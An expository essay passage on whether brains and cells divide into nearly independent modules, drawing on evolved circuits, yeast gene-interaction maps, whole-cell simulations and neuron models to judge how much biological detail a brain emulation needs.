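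In a later experiment, published in 2000, Thompson and Layzell tested every design on four chips at once and scored it by its worst result (Silva and Floriano, 2009, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*). The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. This time they also supplied a clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore, and the circuit used it. When they simulated the design as ordinary digital logic, it behaved exactly as it did on the chips.

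These results conditionally support Hanson. Once the incidental physics varied from test to test, designs that relied on it scored badly, and a model that needs little computation could reproduce the design that survived. But selection separates signals only from things that vary while a system is evolving. A system that such a model can reproduce may still be hard to understand. Silva and Floriano report that nobody could explain exactly how the robust circuit worked, and the experiment did not reward dividing it into modules.

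### Why modules evolve

Simon explained the advantage of modules with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable units of ten parts and joins those together. If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a part is added, Hora finishes a unit without interruption nine times in ten, while Tempus finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, compare this with evolution, which can improve one module at a time without undoing progress elsewhere.

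But an arrangement that helps in the long run won't evolve if it puts organisms at a disadvantage now. Lorenz and colleagues write that biological systems could perform most of their functions better with less modular designs. Suppose, for example, that a small network has two inputs feeding two outputs through four connections, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The network loses fitness for errors and, slightly, for the sum of its squared connection weights, as in a mathematical model that Lorenz and colleagues describe.

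Suppose a network must respond to the inputs (1, 1) with the outputs (1, 1), and the penalty on its connections is the sum of their squared weights. Two separate channels with a weight of 1 each can do this with a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. Four connections with a weight of ½ each give the same outputs with a penalty of 4 × (½)² = 1. The best solution to this fixed task therefore connects every input to every output.

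Now suppose the task alternates with a second one, responding to (1, −1) with (1, −1). The fully connected network fails, because both its outputs are 0. Only the weights of the two separate channels work for both tasks. Whenever one task lasts for a while, the small penalty on weights slowly moves the network back towards a solution in which the channels are connected. Switching tasks restores the separate channels much faster, because errors are penalised more heavily than weights. If the switching stops, the network ends up with connected channels.

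Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had found the same pattern in 2005, when they evolved simulated logic circuits. One goal was to detect whether exactly one of the inputs X and Y was on and exactly one of Z and W was on. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits evolved without modules, and circuits that started out modular soon lost their modules. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between requiring both conditions and requiring at least one. Both goals require the same two comparisons, X with Y and Z with W. These circuits evolved a module for each comparison, and evolved faster. Small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right of an image gave similar results. Lorenz and colleagues note that changing the goals at random did not produce modules.

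In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed that modules can evolve even if the goal never changes. They evolved neural networks on a similar left-and-right image task, selecting only for performance in some runs and for both performance and fewer connections in others. The networks selected for both became much more modular, and many of them handled the left and right sides separately. They also adapted faster to a new task.

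The model with squared weights, which also penalises connections, tends to produce a tangled network under a fixed goal because squaring makes the penalty smaller for several weak connections than for one strong one. A penalty on the number of connections instead favours having few of them. In the two-channel example, the first task needs only one connection to each output, and two of the four ways to choose which input feeds each output give separate channels. A penalty on the number of connections therefore makes modules more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

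Simulations have also produced modules in other ways. Lorenz and colleagues describe one in which selection for stability led to nested modules, and another in which modules appeared only when extinctions kept opening new niches. As of their 2012 review, biologists had not agreed on which mechanism explains the modules in living things.

### Did brains evolve under these conditions?

Brains clearly meet Clune, Mouret and Lipson's condition, because every axon takes up space and uses energy. It is also plausible that brains faced goals that changed but had parts in common, since an animal that switches to new prey still needs to see, remember and move. If so, functions whose demands have barely changed, such as the control of breathing, should be less modular.

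However, these experiments can't show how separate a brain's modules are. The evolved networks were tiny, and their tasks split into two halves. Much of higher cognition combines information from many sources, which leaves selection fewer separate tasks to divide among modules. A network can also be modular without being nearly decomposable, because its modules may still affect one another strongly.

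The case that brains evolved to tolerate variation in fine detail is stronger. As Myers pointed out in criticising Kurzweil, the genome doesn't specify each neuron's exact shape and connections. The same genes must therefore be able to build a working brain from somewhat different cells each time, much as Thompson and Layzell's design had to work on four different chips. A design that relied on the quirks of one cell would not work in the next generation. Brains could still have evolved to depend on anything that the body keeps steady, such as a mammal's brain temperature. That shouldn't be much of a problem for a modeller, because a simulation can hold the same quantities constant.

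Learning is more like Thompson's first experiment. It adjusts a single brain, made of the same cells, for years, so synapses could come to compensate for the oddities of particular neurons, or even exploit them. A model built from typical neurons would leave out those oddities, so it might fail as a copy of a particular person.

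## How interconnected are the pathways inside a cell?

Bray's objection to one-line synapses was about chemistry. Biologists know more about how a cell's chemistry divides into separate parts in bacteria and yeast than in neurons. In those organisms they can disable genes one or two at a time, rebuild some of their machinery in a test tube and, for the smallest bacteria, simulate the entire cell.

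### What a pathway map leaves out

Textbooks and databases summarise a cell's chemistry in pathway maps. On a metabolic map, each arrow stands for a reaction that turns one small molecule into another, and is usually labelled with the enzyme (the protein that speeds up the reaction). A signalling map shows how an event at the cell's surface, such as the arrival of a hormone, affects one protein after another inside the cell. Different marks show whether each protein activates or inhibits the next.

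The hundreds of crossing lines on a map of a whole cell don't mean that everything in the cell depends strongly on everything else. Most maps leave out how fast each reaction runs, how many copies of each molecule there are and where in the cell they are. The four cubicles in a row would have the same diagram whether heat passed through the middle wall at a rate of 0.01 or 1, but a modeller could treat the rooms separately only if the rate were 0.01. Two proteins joined by a line may rarely meet, because they sit in different compartments or the cell makes them at different times.

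Maps can also hide connections. Most of a cell's work is powered by ATP, a molecule that carries energy. *A biochemical network modeling of a whole-cell* points out that many processes both affect the concentration of ATP and depend on it. Maps usually print ATP separately beside each reaction that uses it. If they showed it as a single dot, that dot would connect almost every pathway to every other. How much this matters depends on how far the ATP level moves when one process speeds up. If the cell holds the level nearly constant, the processes barely affect one another through it.

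Even the borders between pathways are partly a matter of convention. *Quantifying Modularity in the Evolution of Biomolecular Systems* (2004) tested whether the genes of a pathway tend to be present or absent together across the genomes of 110 species. In the EcoCyc database, where pathways average about four genes, 93% of pathways stayed together better than randomly scattered genes. In KEGG, where maps average about 32 genes, 48% did. A stricter comparison, which allowed for kinship between species and for genome size, cut these figures to 50% and 3%. Genes that evolve together needn't interact strongly in a living cell, but the gap between the databases is a reason not to assume that a pathway drawn on a chart is a module.

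### Parts that work outside their cell

Biologists who think cells are modular usually define a module as a set of molecules that together perform a function separable from those of other modules. Some modules are separated in space, such as the ribosome, which carries out all the reactions that join amino acids into proteins within one particle. Modules can also be separated chemically. Signalling proteins mix with thousands of others, but each binds only a few partners, which keeps its signal within its own pathway.

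The best evidence for modules comes from taking them out of the cell. Biochemists have mixed purified components in test tubes and got them to copy DNA, make proteins and break down sugar. When a module is too hard to rebuild, researchers have sometimes moved it into another kind of cell. They put ion channels and pumps from nerve and muscle cells into cells that normally can't fire, and those cells produced electrical pulses. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had already reproduced the pulse in equations, using measured currents, before anyone identified the channel proteins that carry those currents.

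In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell called SpudCell entirely from non-living ingredients. It feeds, grows, copies its genome and divides. Its DNA sits on seven separate rings instead of one chromosome. *完全由非生命化学成分组成， 拥有完整生命周期的合成细胞创建* (刘, 2026) reports that this layout lets the team adjust the cell's functions independently. SpudCell is evidence that a cell can be modular, but because people chose its layout, it isn't evidence that evolved cells are modular.

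Rebuilding a part outside the cell shows that its components are enough to do its job. Inside a cell, the same components share energy, raw materials and binding partners with the rest of the cell, so the part may work at a different speed or respond to different things.

### Cross-talk between pathways

Signalling pathways are the hardest case for the modular view. Two pathways with n components each have n² possible links between them, or 100 if each has ten proteins. A modeller needs to know which of these links exist, how fast each reaction runs and how activity in one pathway changes the rates in the other. Compartments make this harder, because the same molecule can carry one signal at the membrane and another in the nucleus. Many components also come in several variants that do overlapping jobs at different speeds.

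Some of a cell's behaviour exists only because its pathways are linked. Researchers simulated four signalling pathways that interact on the receiving side of a synapse. The linked network combined signals that arrived on different time scales, and its feedback loops acted as switches with two stable states. Each switch stays in whichever state the last strong signal put it in. A model that ran the four pathways separately would lose these switches.

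But four linked pathways can form one module if their links to the rest of the cell are much weaker. A modeller who knows what flips a two-state switch may also be able to replace the switch with a single on-off variable. Cross-talk of this kind changes where the modules' borders lie, and perhaps how big the modules are. It would support the spaghetti view only if it were so extensive that no borders remained.

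Cells also prevent many possible links from forming. Scaffold proteins hold the members of a pathway next to one another in the right order, which can make reactions between the intended partners orders of magnitude more efficient than if the molecules drifted freely.

### Disabling two genes at a time

The largest count of the relevant links comes from baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues reported on about 23 million strains that each carried mutations in two genes. They compared each strain's growth with the growth expected from the effects of the two single mutations. If the genes act independently, the effects should multiply. For example, if one mutation cuts growth to 90% of normal and another cuts it to 80%, a strain with both should grow at 72%.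 Geneticists call a clear departure from this prediction a genetic interaction. In the most extreme cases, yeast survives either mutation alone but dies with both.

Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 interactions in which the double mutant did worse than predicted and about 350,000 in which it did better. Together these make up about 4% of the strains. (The share of gene pairs could be somewhat different. The strains involved 5,416 genes, which form only 14.7 million pairs, so the experiment must have tested many pairs more than once.)

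This bears on Koch and Jogalekar's worry that components might behave unpredictably in combination. About 96% of the strains showed no clear departure from the growth expected from the single mutants. This is only partly reassuring, because yeast can do without most of its genes when they fail one at a time, and two mutations that each do little will usually do little together. The experiment also measured only growth and tested only pairs of genes. Still, if yeast were as tangled as spaghetti code, one would expect well over 4% of the strains to depart clearly from the prediction.

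Essential genes, which yeast can't live without, had five times as many interactions as other genes. Costanzo and colleagues studied them using weakened versions that still let the cell grow. They also compared each gene's full list of interactions with every other gene's. Genes whose lists had a correlation above 0.4 formed small groups that corresponded to single pathways or protein complexes. At correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, these groups merged into larger ones for processes such as DNA repair, and at still lower correlations into groups for whole compartments of the cell. These nested groups are much like the cubicles within rooms in Simon's building.

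On the full map, Costanzo and colleagues identified 17 dense regions, each rich in genes for related functions. But these regions covered only 1,343 genes, about a quarter of the total, and the nested grouping used just 936 genes, each with at least one close match. Many of the remaining genes may belong to modules that the data were too weak to show. Others may serve several modules.

A genetic interaction is also different from a physical connection. Two genes may interact because their proteins bind to each other, or because each provides a backup route to the same product. In a healthy cell, these backup routes might barely affect each other. The yeast map is therefore good evidence about which functions come to depend on each other when something breaks, but weaker evidence about how strongly the processes in an intact cell affect one another, which is what a modeller needs to know.

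### When a connection changes the part upstream

A part can behave differently once another part is connected to it. A car's headlights dim when the starter motor draws current, because the battery's voltage depends on what is attached to it. In *Modular cell biology*, Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag (2008) study the same effect in cells and call it retroactivity.

Their main example is a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off by binding to DNA. Suppose a cell makes the protein at a rate k and breaks down a fraction δ of the free molecules per unit of time. With nothing attached, the number of free molecules X follows

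dX/dt = k − δX.

Now let the protein bind to p sites on the DNA, where it is safe from breakdown. Let K be the value of X at which half the sites are occupied. If binding is fast, the number of occupied sites is pX/(K + X). To raise X by one, the cell must now also supply the molecules that the sites soak up, which is pK/(K + X)² extra molecules for each one that stays free. The equation becomes

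dX/dt = (k − δX) / (1 + pK/(K + X)²).

The retroactivity R is the fraction by which the connection reduces the rate of change:

R = 1 / (1 + (K + X)²/(pK)).

Suppose there are 100 sites, with K = 10 and X = 10. The sites then absorb 2.5 molecules for each one that stays free, so R is 0.71 and X changes 3.5 times more slowly than it would in isolation. If X is 100 instead, R is only 0.08. Retroactivity is large when the protein is scarce compared with its binding sites, or when it binds to them tightly. In this model X eventually settles at k/δ with or without the sites, so the connection changes the timing but not the resting level. That could matter a lot for a circuit that keeps time, such as a cell's daily clock.

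Cells can insulate a part from its load by putting a fast stage between them. A phosphorylation cycle can serve as this stage. One enzyme attaches a phosphate group to a protein, another removes it, and only one form of the protein acts on the next part. If the cycle responds 100 times faster than the signal it follows, a load that slows it 3.5-fold still leaves it about 29 times faster than the signal, so it keeps up. Del Vecchio and colleagues took the idea from electronic amplifiers. Phosphorylation cycles are common in signalling pathways, though cells have to use ATP to keep them running.

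Parts can also affect one another without a direct connection. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* lists competition for shared resources and effects on the cell's growth among the reasons a module's behaviour depends on its surroundings. A gene that occupies many ribosomes, for instance, leaves fewer for every other gene. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* calls living systems "quasi-modular" because they fail the tests for both modularity and full interconnection.

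These effects are easier to model than dense interconnections would be. The upstream equation needs one extra term, which depends on the number of binding sites and how tightly they bind, but not on what the genes at those sites do. Competition for ribosomes likewise acts through one quantity, the number of free ribosomes. The practical danger is assuming that a part measured on its own will run at the same speed back in the cell.

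### Many parameters, few combinations

Even a model with all the right terms needs values for its reaction rates. Models of signalling pathways often have dozens of these rates, and many are hard to measure inside a living cell. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of cell processes and found that all of them were "sloppy", meaning that their behaviour depended heavily on a few combinations of parameters and very little on the rest.

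In a simple case, a protein switches on at rate a and off at rate b. The long-run share of molecules that are on is a/(a + b), which depends only on the ratio of the rates. Rates of 2 and 1 per second give 67%, and so do rates of 200 and 100. If everything downstream responds over minutes, these two pairs of rates have indistinguishable effects. An experiment on the cell's slow behaviour could therefore determine the ratio precisely while leaving each rate uncertain by a factor of 100.

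To find such combinations in larger models, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how much the output changed when several parameters changed together. This gives a set of independent combinations, each with an eigenvalue that measures how sensitive the output is to it. The mismatch in output grows with the square of the change, so if one combination's eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another's, it must change a thousand times as much to have the same effect. The eigenvalues typically covered at least a millionfold range and were spread fairly evenly across it, with no obvious gap between the combinations that mattered and those that didn't.

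Sloppiness makes some kinds of modelling easier than Allen and Greaves would have expected. Fitting all the parameters at once to a system's overall behaviour can produce accurate predictions even if most individual rates remain unknown. But sloppiness also makes it harder to build a model from the bottom up, because nearly every rate has to be measured extremely precisely before the predictions become reliable.

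This is evidence about how much detail a model needs, but it doesn't show that cells divide into modules, because a single important combination could include rates from across the network. Which combinations matter also depends on the behaviour being predicted, so a rate that makes no difference in ordinary conditions might become crucial when a drug is added. Sloppiness is also a property of models, which contain only the processes their builders knew about.

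### Simulating a whole cell

Whole-cell simulation tests the modular view more directly, by modelling the processes separately, joining the models and checking whether the result behaves like the cell. Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, did this for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. They divided its workings into 28 processes, such as metabolism, DNA copying and protein breakdown, and used whatever mathematics suited each one. Every process ran on its own for one second of simulated time. The program then updated a shared record of the cell's state, including the numbers of each molecule, and all 28 processes started the next second from that record.

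That procedure assumes that the cell is nearly decomposable, with one second as the short run. One result shows how the processes affect one another over longer periods. The wait before DNA copying began varied by 64% between simulated cells, and the time spent copying by 39%, but the length of the whole life cycle varied by only 9%. Cells that started copying late had built up more of the building blocks of DNA, so they copied faster. Nobody programmed this compensation into the model; it arose because two processes shared a pool of molecules and interacted only through the size of that pool.

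The model's accuracy was mixed. It correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without a given gene in 79% of cases, but *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* counts 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so guessing "essential" every time would be right for about 73%. When Karr and colleagues measured the growth of 12 strains that each lacked a working copy of one gene, two-thirds of the model's predictions were consistent with the results. Every concentration in one set of measurements from another bacterium, *E. coli*, was within a factor of ten of the model's value, as were 70% of those in a second set. The modelled processes also left roughly half of the cell's energy production unexplained.

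*Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one cell division took 10 hours, about as long as the real cell needs. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that each run took about a day on a single processor core.

The newest model of this kind also tracks where things are in three dimensions. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes, as it copies its chromosome, grows and divides. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating one 105-minute life cycle takes six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times slower than the real cell. Copying the chromosome took so much computation that the team dedicated one of the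 two processors to it.

On average, the simulated life cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced measured ribosome counts and the lifetimes of the RNA copies of genes. But some of the agreement was built in, since imaging data constrained the growth of the cell's surface and the speed of DNA copying came from measurements on related bacteria. The model also needed a small fictitious force for the crucial step of pulling the two daughter chromosomes apart, as Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026) explain in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*.

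To find out whether the cell could separate its chromosomes without the extra force, Maytin and colleagues took the chromosome out of the whole-cell model and replaced metabolism and most other processes with simple growth curves. In these simulations, proteins that gather DNA into loops could separate the chromosomes if the loops covered enough of the DNA. So a modeller can study one part of this cell in detail while using a few curves for much of the rest. But in this simplified model, the DNA pushed ribosomes towards the edge of the cell, whereas images of real cells show them spread evenly through it. Maytin and colleagues suspect that the model lacks some physical process, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands of DNA.

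The 2012 and 2026 models cover similar numbers of genes, but the first ran about as fast as a living cell, while the second runs about 80 times slower, even on much newer hardware. Most of the difference arises because the second model follows molecules through space, which takes far more computation than counting them. Dividing the cell into processes made both models possible to build, but the second still takes a lot of computation to run.

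Neurons are also far bigger than these bacteria. A newly divided JCVI-syn3A cell is about 0.4 micrometres across. A neuron's cell body measuring 15 micrometres across has about 50,000 times the volume, not counting the neuron's branches. Simulating billions of neurons this way is far from feasible, so any brain model has to include only the molecular processes that affect a neuron's signals.

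## How much neuron biology must a brain model keep?

Neuron models range from one equation per cell to thousands. The extra biology in the larger models matters to the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals a cell sends, which are mostly spikes.

### From one equation to thousands

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, meaning that it treats the cell as one unit and ignores its shape. Its only variable is the voltage V across the membrane, which follows

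τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t).

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance and V_rest is the voltage without input. The time constant τ, often about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect of an input decays. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts (mV) above rest and each incoming spike raises V by 5 mV. Three spikes that arrive together make the neuron fire. Three that arrive 10 milliseconds apart raise V by only 9.9 mV, because some of the voltage added by the first two has leaked away. The model leaves out how a spike arises, where on the cell each input lands, and any effect that events before the last spike might still have on the cell.

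The equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 produce the spike instead of assuming it. They describe a patch of membrane with sodium, potassium and leak currents:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance, each g is the largest conductance that one kind of channel can provide, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates on the channels. Each gate x opens at a rate α and closes at a rate β, both of which depend on the voltage:

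dx/dt = α(V)(1 − x) − β(V)x

When V rises, the m gates open sodium channels in a fraction of a millisecond, and the sodium that flows in raises V further. The slower h gates then shut the sodium channels while the n gates open potassium channels, which brings V back down.

These equations already rely on scale separation. They don't track single sodium channels, only the share that are open, which is the term m³h. Real channels open and close at random, but if 10,000 of them are each open half the time, the open share is between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. The thinnest branches have far fewer channels, so chance matters more there.

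A compartmental neuron model divides the cell's branches into many pieces and gives each piece an equation like Hodgkin and Huxley's, with an added term for current from neighbouring pieces. This current is proportional to the difference in voltage, and it flows between pieces as heat flowed between the cubicles in Simon's building. *NOBLE* (2025) describes how to build such models of human neurons. Researchers trace a real cell's shape, spread ion channels over its body and dendrites, and run an evolutionary search for channel densities that reproduce the cell's recorded responses to injected current. The models still omit most of the cell's chemistry, including protein replacement and usually the reactions that strengthen or weaken synapses.

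### Copying a detailed neuron with an artificial network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how much of a compartmental model's complexity shows up in its output. They used a model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from those input spikes alone.

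Beniaguev and colleagues' main score, the AUC, is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A network with a single hidden unit copied an integrate-and-fire neuron with a score of 0.997. For the pyramidal neuron, they needed seven layers of 128 units to reach 0.991. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

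Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptor. It responds to glutamate, the main chemical that excites neurons in the cortex, but it passes much current only if the voltage around it is already raised. In the standard formula, the share of glutamate-bound receptors that can pass current is 1/(1 + e^(−0.08V)/3.57), with V in millivolts, which gives about 1% at −70 mV and 24% at −30 mV. The effect of a synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours on the same branch have just been active, which a point neuron can't represent. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a network with one layer of 128 units copied the simplified neuron as well as the seven-layer network had copied the original.

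This partly supports Bray's complaint about one-line synapses, because leaving out a single kind of protein changed what the neuron computed. But the detailed model represented that protein's sensitivity to voltage with one short formula. It didn't simulate the protein's structure or the hundreds of other proteins around it.

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was only an upper limit, and that a different design might need far fewer units. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design, the ELM neuron, which has about 20 memory variables that each fade at their own rate. At every step, a small network updates these variables using their current values and the new input. In one version, the model first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, so the small network receives 45 branch totals instead of 1,278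 separate inputs.

| Substitute for the detailed neuron | Adjustable parameters | Spike score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM with branch totals, 15 memory variables | 5,329 | 0.992 |
| ELM with branch totals, 20 memory variables | 8,104 | 0.992 |
| ELM without branch totals, 20 memory variables | about 53,000 | 0.992 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

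Of the 8,104 parameters in the third row, 4,500 are synapse strengths. The other 3,600 or so describe the rest of the neuron's behaviour, and 20 changing variables replace the thousands of coupled equations in the detailed model. A model can therefore leave out much of a neuron's electrical detail and still predict its spikes, though the integrate-and-fire model leaves out too much. The smaller version's predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored which inputs were neighbours, so a modeller using it needs to know which branch each synapse is on.

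A copy can score near 1 and still make many mistakes, because milliseconds without a spike vastly outnumber those with one. When Beniaguev and colleagues converted the output of their copy of the integrate-and-fire neuron into a spike train, they allowed false spikes in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a real spike. This gave about two false spikes a second, for a neuron that fired about twice a second. Many of these were probably real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late. All these substitutes also copy a model of a neuron, driven by random input and with synapses that never learn, so they can't restore anything that model left out.

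### Human neurons and one model per type

Human neurons seem harder to copy than rat neurons. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, on each of 24 model neurons and used the network's errors to measure the neuron's complexity. On the scale given in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the collection of networks released with the study, a neuron copied with an AUC of 0.99 scores 0.5 and one copied with an AUC of only 0.9 scores 1. Pyramidal neurons from human cortex scored higher than those from rats. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, traces the difference mainly to their larger, differently branched dendrites and to denser NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. So a model size that works for rats may not be enough for people. The study doesn't show that human thought depends on the difference,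 though *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (Steigman, 2026) suggests it might.

A brain model also needs a way to cover billions of neurons without fitting each one separately. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung hoped that neuron types would make this possible. If neurons of one type have the same distribution of ion channels, modellers can build one model per type and take the rest from a connectome.

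Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this idea in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*. They used data from detailed compartmental models of 37 cells to train one fast substitute for each of three types of inhibitory neuron (neurons that make others less likely to fire) from human cortex. On one workstation, a detailed model took about 3.6 seconds to compute a response, while the substitute took about a thousandth of a second.

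On most measures, the substitutes matched the detailed models better than the detailed models matched the real cells. The substitutes' voltage errors against the detailed models were 2% to 3%, compared with 13% to 24% for the detailed models against recordings. Their spike counts were off by 12% to 19%, compared with 35% to 50% for the detailed models. Further work on shrinking neuron models would therefore gain little here until the detailed models fit real neurons better.

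The results gave less support to Seung's hope. The substitute needed six measured features of each modelled neuron, such as the number of spikes it fires in response to a standard current. Without them, it never predicted a spike. Even with them, when Ghafourpour and colleagues tested it on two cells kept out of training, its spike counts were off by 53% and the measure based on the gaps between spikes was off by 75%. Two cells make a small test sample, and a substitute trained on more than about 15 cells per type might do better. For now, it looks as if a neuron's type gives the general form of its model, but the model also needs some values specific to that cell, which a map of connections doesn't contain.

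The test was also easy in one respect, because it used steady currents rather than input from thousands of synapses on different branches. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a slower substitute that works across several kinds of stimulus and reproduces the range of responses a neuron can give to the same current. It has not yet been applied to neurons that affect one another.

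If a model only has to replace a brain's function, it's unclear whether complex neurons are worth including. *What can a neuron compute*, a 2026 preprint, reports that a single model pyramidal neuron with optimised synapses can classify images and sounds, and does this much better than an integrate-and-fire neuron. But a network of simpler units might do the same work. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks of ELM neurons and varied their number and complexity. For a fixed total of parameters, networks with neurons of intermediate complexity were best at predicting text. When the number of parameters in a layer quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory variables each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Complex neurons can therefore use parameters efficiently, but adding neurons also improved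 performance, which suggests that using more units can partly make up for their simplicity. These networks learned by a method that brains probably don't use, and a parameter count doesn't measure how much energy a neuron uses in an animal.

### Different settings, same rhythm

Researchers have studied how precise a neuron model's parameters must be in a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The circuit's neurons fire in three groups, always in the same order, in a cycle of about one and a half seconds called the pyloric rhythm.

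Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to override almost everything else in the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20% produced bursts in the right order. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, 15 features of the rhythm also fell within the ranges found in recordings from 99 lobsters.

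The circuits that passed had very little else in common. They included every combination of the neuron versions. Six of the seven synapses took every strength that Prinz and colleagues tried. The seventh, between the two groups of neurons that fire later in the cycle, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on all 15 features had widely different synapses.

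A modeller still can't pick values at random, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. The values can vary only in combinations that work together. A strong synapse in one place needs suitable synapses and neurons elsewhere, much as only the ratio of two reaction rates mattered in the sloppy models of cell chemistry. Averaging can fail for the same reason. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues took model neurons that all fired in the same way, averaged their channel densities and got a neuron that fired differently.

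Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits could settle whether real circuits vary this much. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected real crab neurons, one at a time, to a simulated neuron, using an electrode to imitate the synapses. The crab neurons differed severalfold in properties such as how readily they fired, but each produced similar rhythms at some setting of the artificial synapse and of one added membrane current. This confirms that adjusting synapses and membrane currents can compensate for differences between living neurons, though it doesn't show how often animals use such compensation.

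Any of the 452,516 circuits would drive a stomach, which is encouraging for building a functional replacement. Emulation is harder because a recording of the rhythm isn't enough to identify the circuit that produced it. The choice of circuit matters when conditions change. Many chemicals alter the pyloric rhythm, and Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer of their circuits would keep working properly with those chemicals present. Disturbing a circuit and recording its response therefore reveals more about its parameters than recording it undisturbed.

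A wiring map with synapse strengths wouldn't be enough either. Prinz and colleagues gave five circuits identical synapses but different versions of the neurons. One produced a normal rhythm. In the others, some neurons fell silent, or the bursts became irregular, skipped cycles or came in the wrong order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compares the two kinds of parameter in 100 model circuits with different settings but similar rhythms. Changes to the neurons' own channels, which electron microscopy doesn't measure, disrupted their rhythms more easily than changes to the synapses.

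### One extra spike

Lee had argued that small errors in each model neuron would build up until a brain simulation failed. In an experiment published in 2010, Michael London and colleagues measured how much a small disturbance affects real neurons. They recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers, and found that a small extra input, like the one a single incoming spike produces, raised a neuron's chance of firing by about two percentage points. Since each neuron connects to roughly 1,500 others, one extra spike should cause about 28 more spikes among the cells that receive it. They also found that triggering a single spike in one neuron measurably raised the firing rate of nearby cells.

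If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, they would cause 784 more, which would cause about 22,000 more. Total activity doesn't grow like this, because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which hold it down. But the extra spikes soon change which cells fire and exactly when. London and colleagues calculated that this process keeps every neuron's voltage fluctuating by about 2.2 to 4.5 mV in a way that carries no information.

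London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which information is carried by how many spikes neurons fire over a period, not by the exact time of each spike. Exact timing could still carry information despite the noise if many neurons fired together and pushed their targets over the threshold with one large, fast jump in voltage. The team looked for such jumps and found very few.

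This conclusion has limits. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski showed that a cortical neuron in a slice of tissue can repeat its spikes to within about a millisecond when it receives the same fluctuating current again. So the cell can be precise, and most of the irregularity in its spiking comes from the network around it. Other parts of the brain do use precise timing. Circuits in the brainstem, for example, locate sounds by comparing their arrival times at the two ears, which differ by well under a millisecond. A model of those circuits has to keep detail that a model of the cortex might drop.

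For the cortex, the result means that Lee was right about divergence but probably wrong about failure. Synapses constantly fail at random, so a living brain copes with disturbances at least as large as one misplaced spike. To meet Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, a model's errors must stay below the noise, estimated at 2.2 to 4.5 mV. The best ELM substitutes predict the detailed neuron's voltage with a typical error of about 0.6 mV, well below that range. The integrate-and-fire version's error is about 2.3 mV, near the range's lower end.

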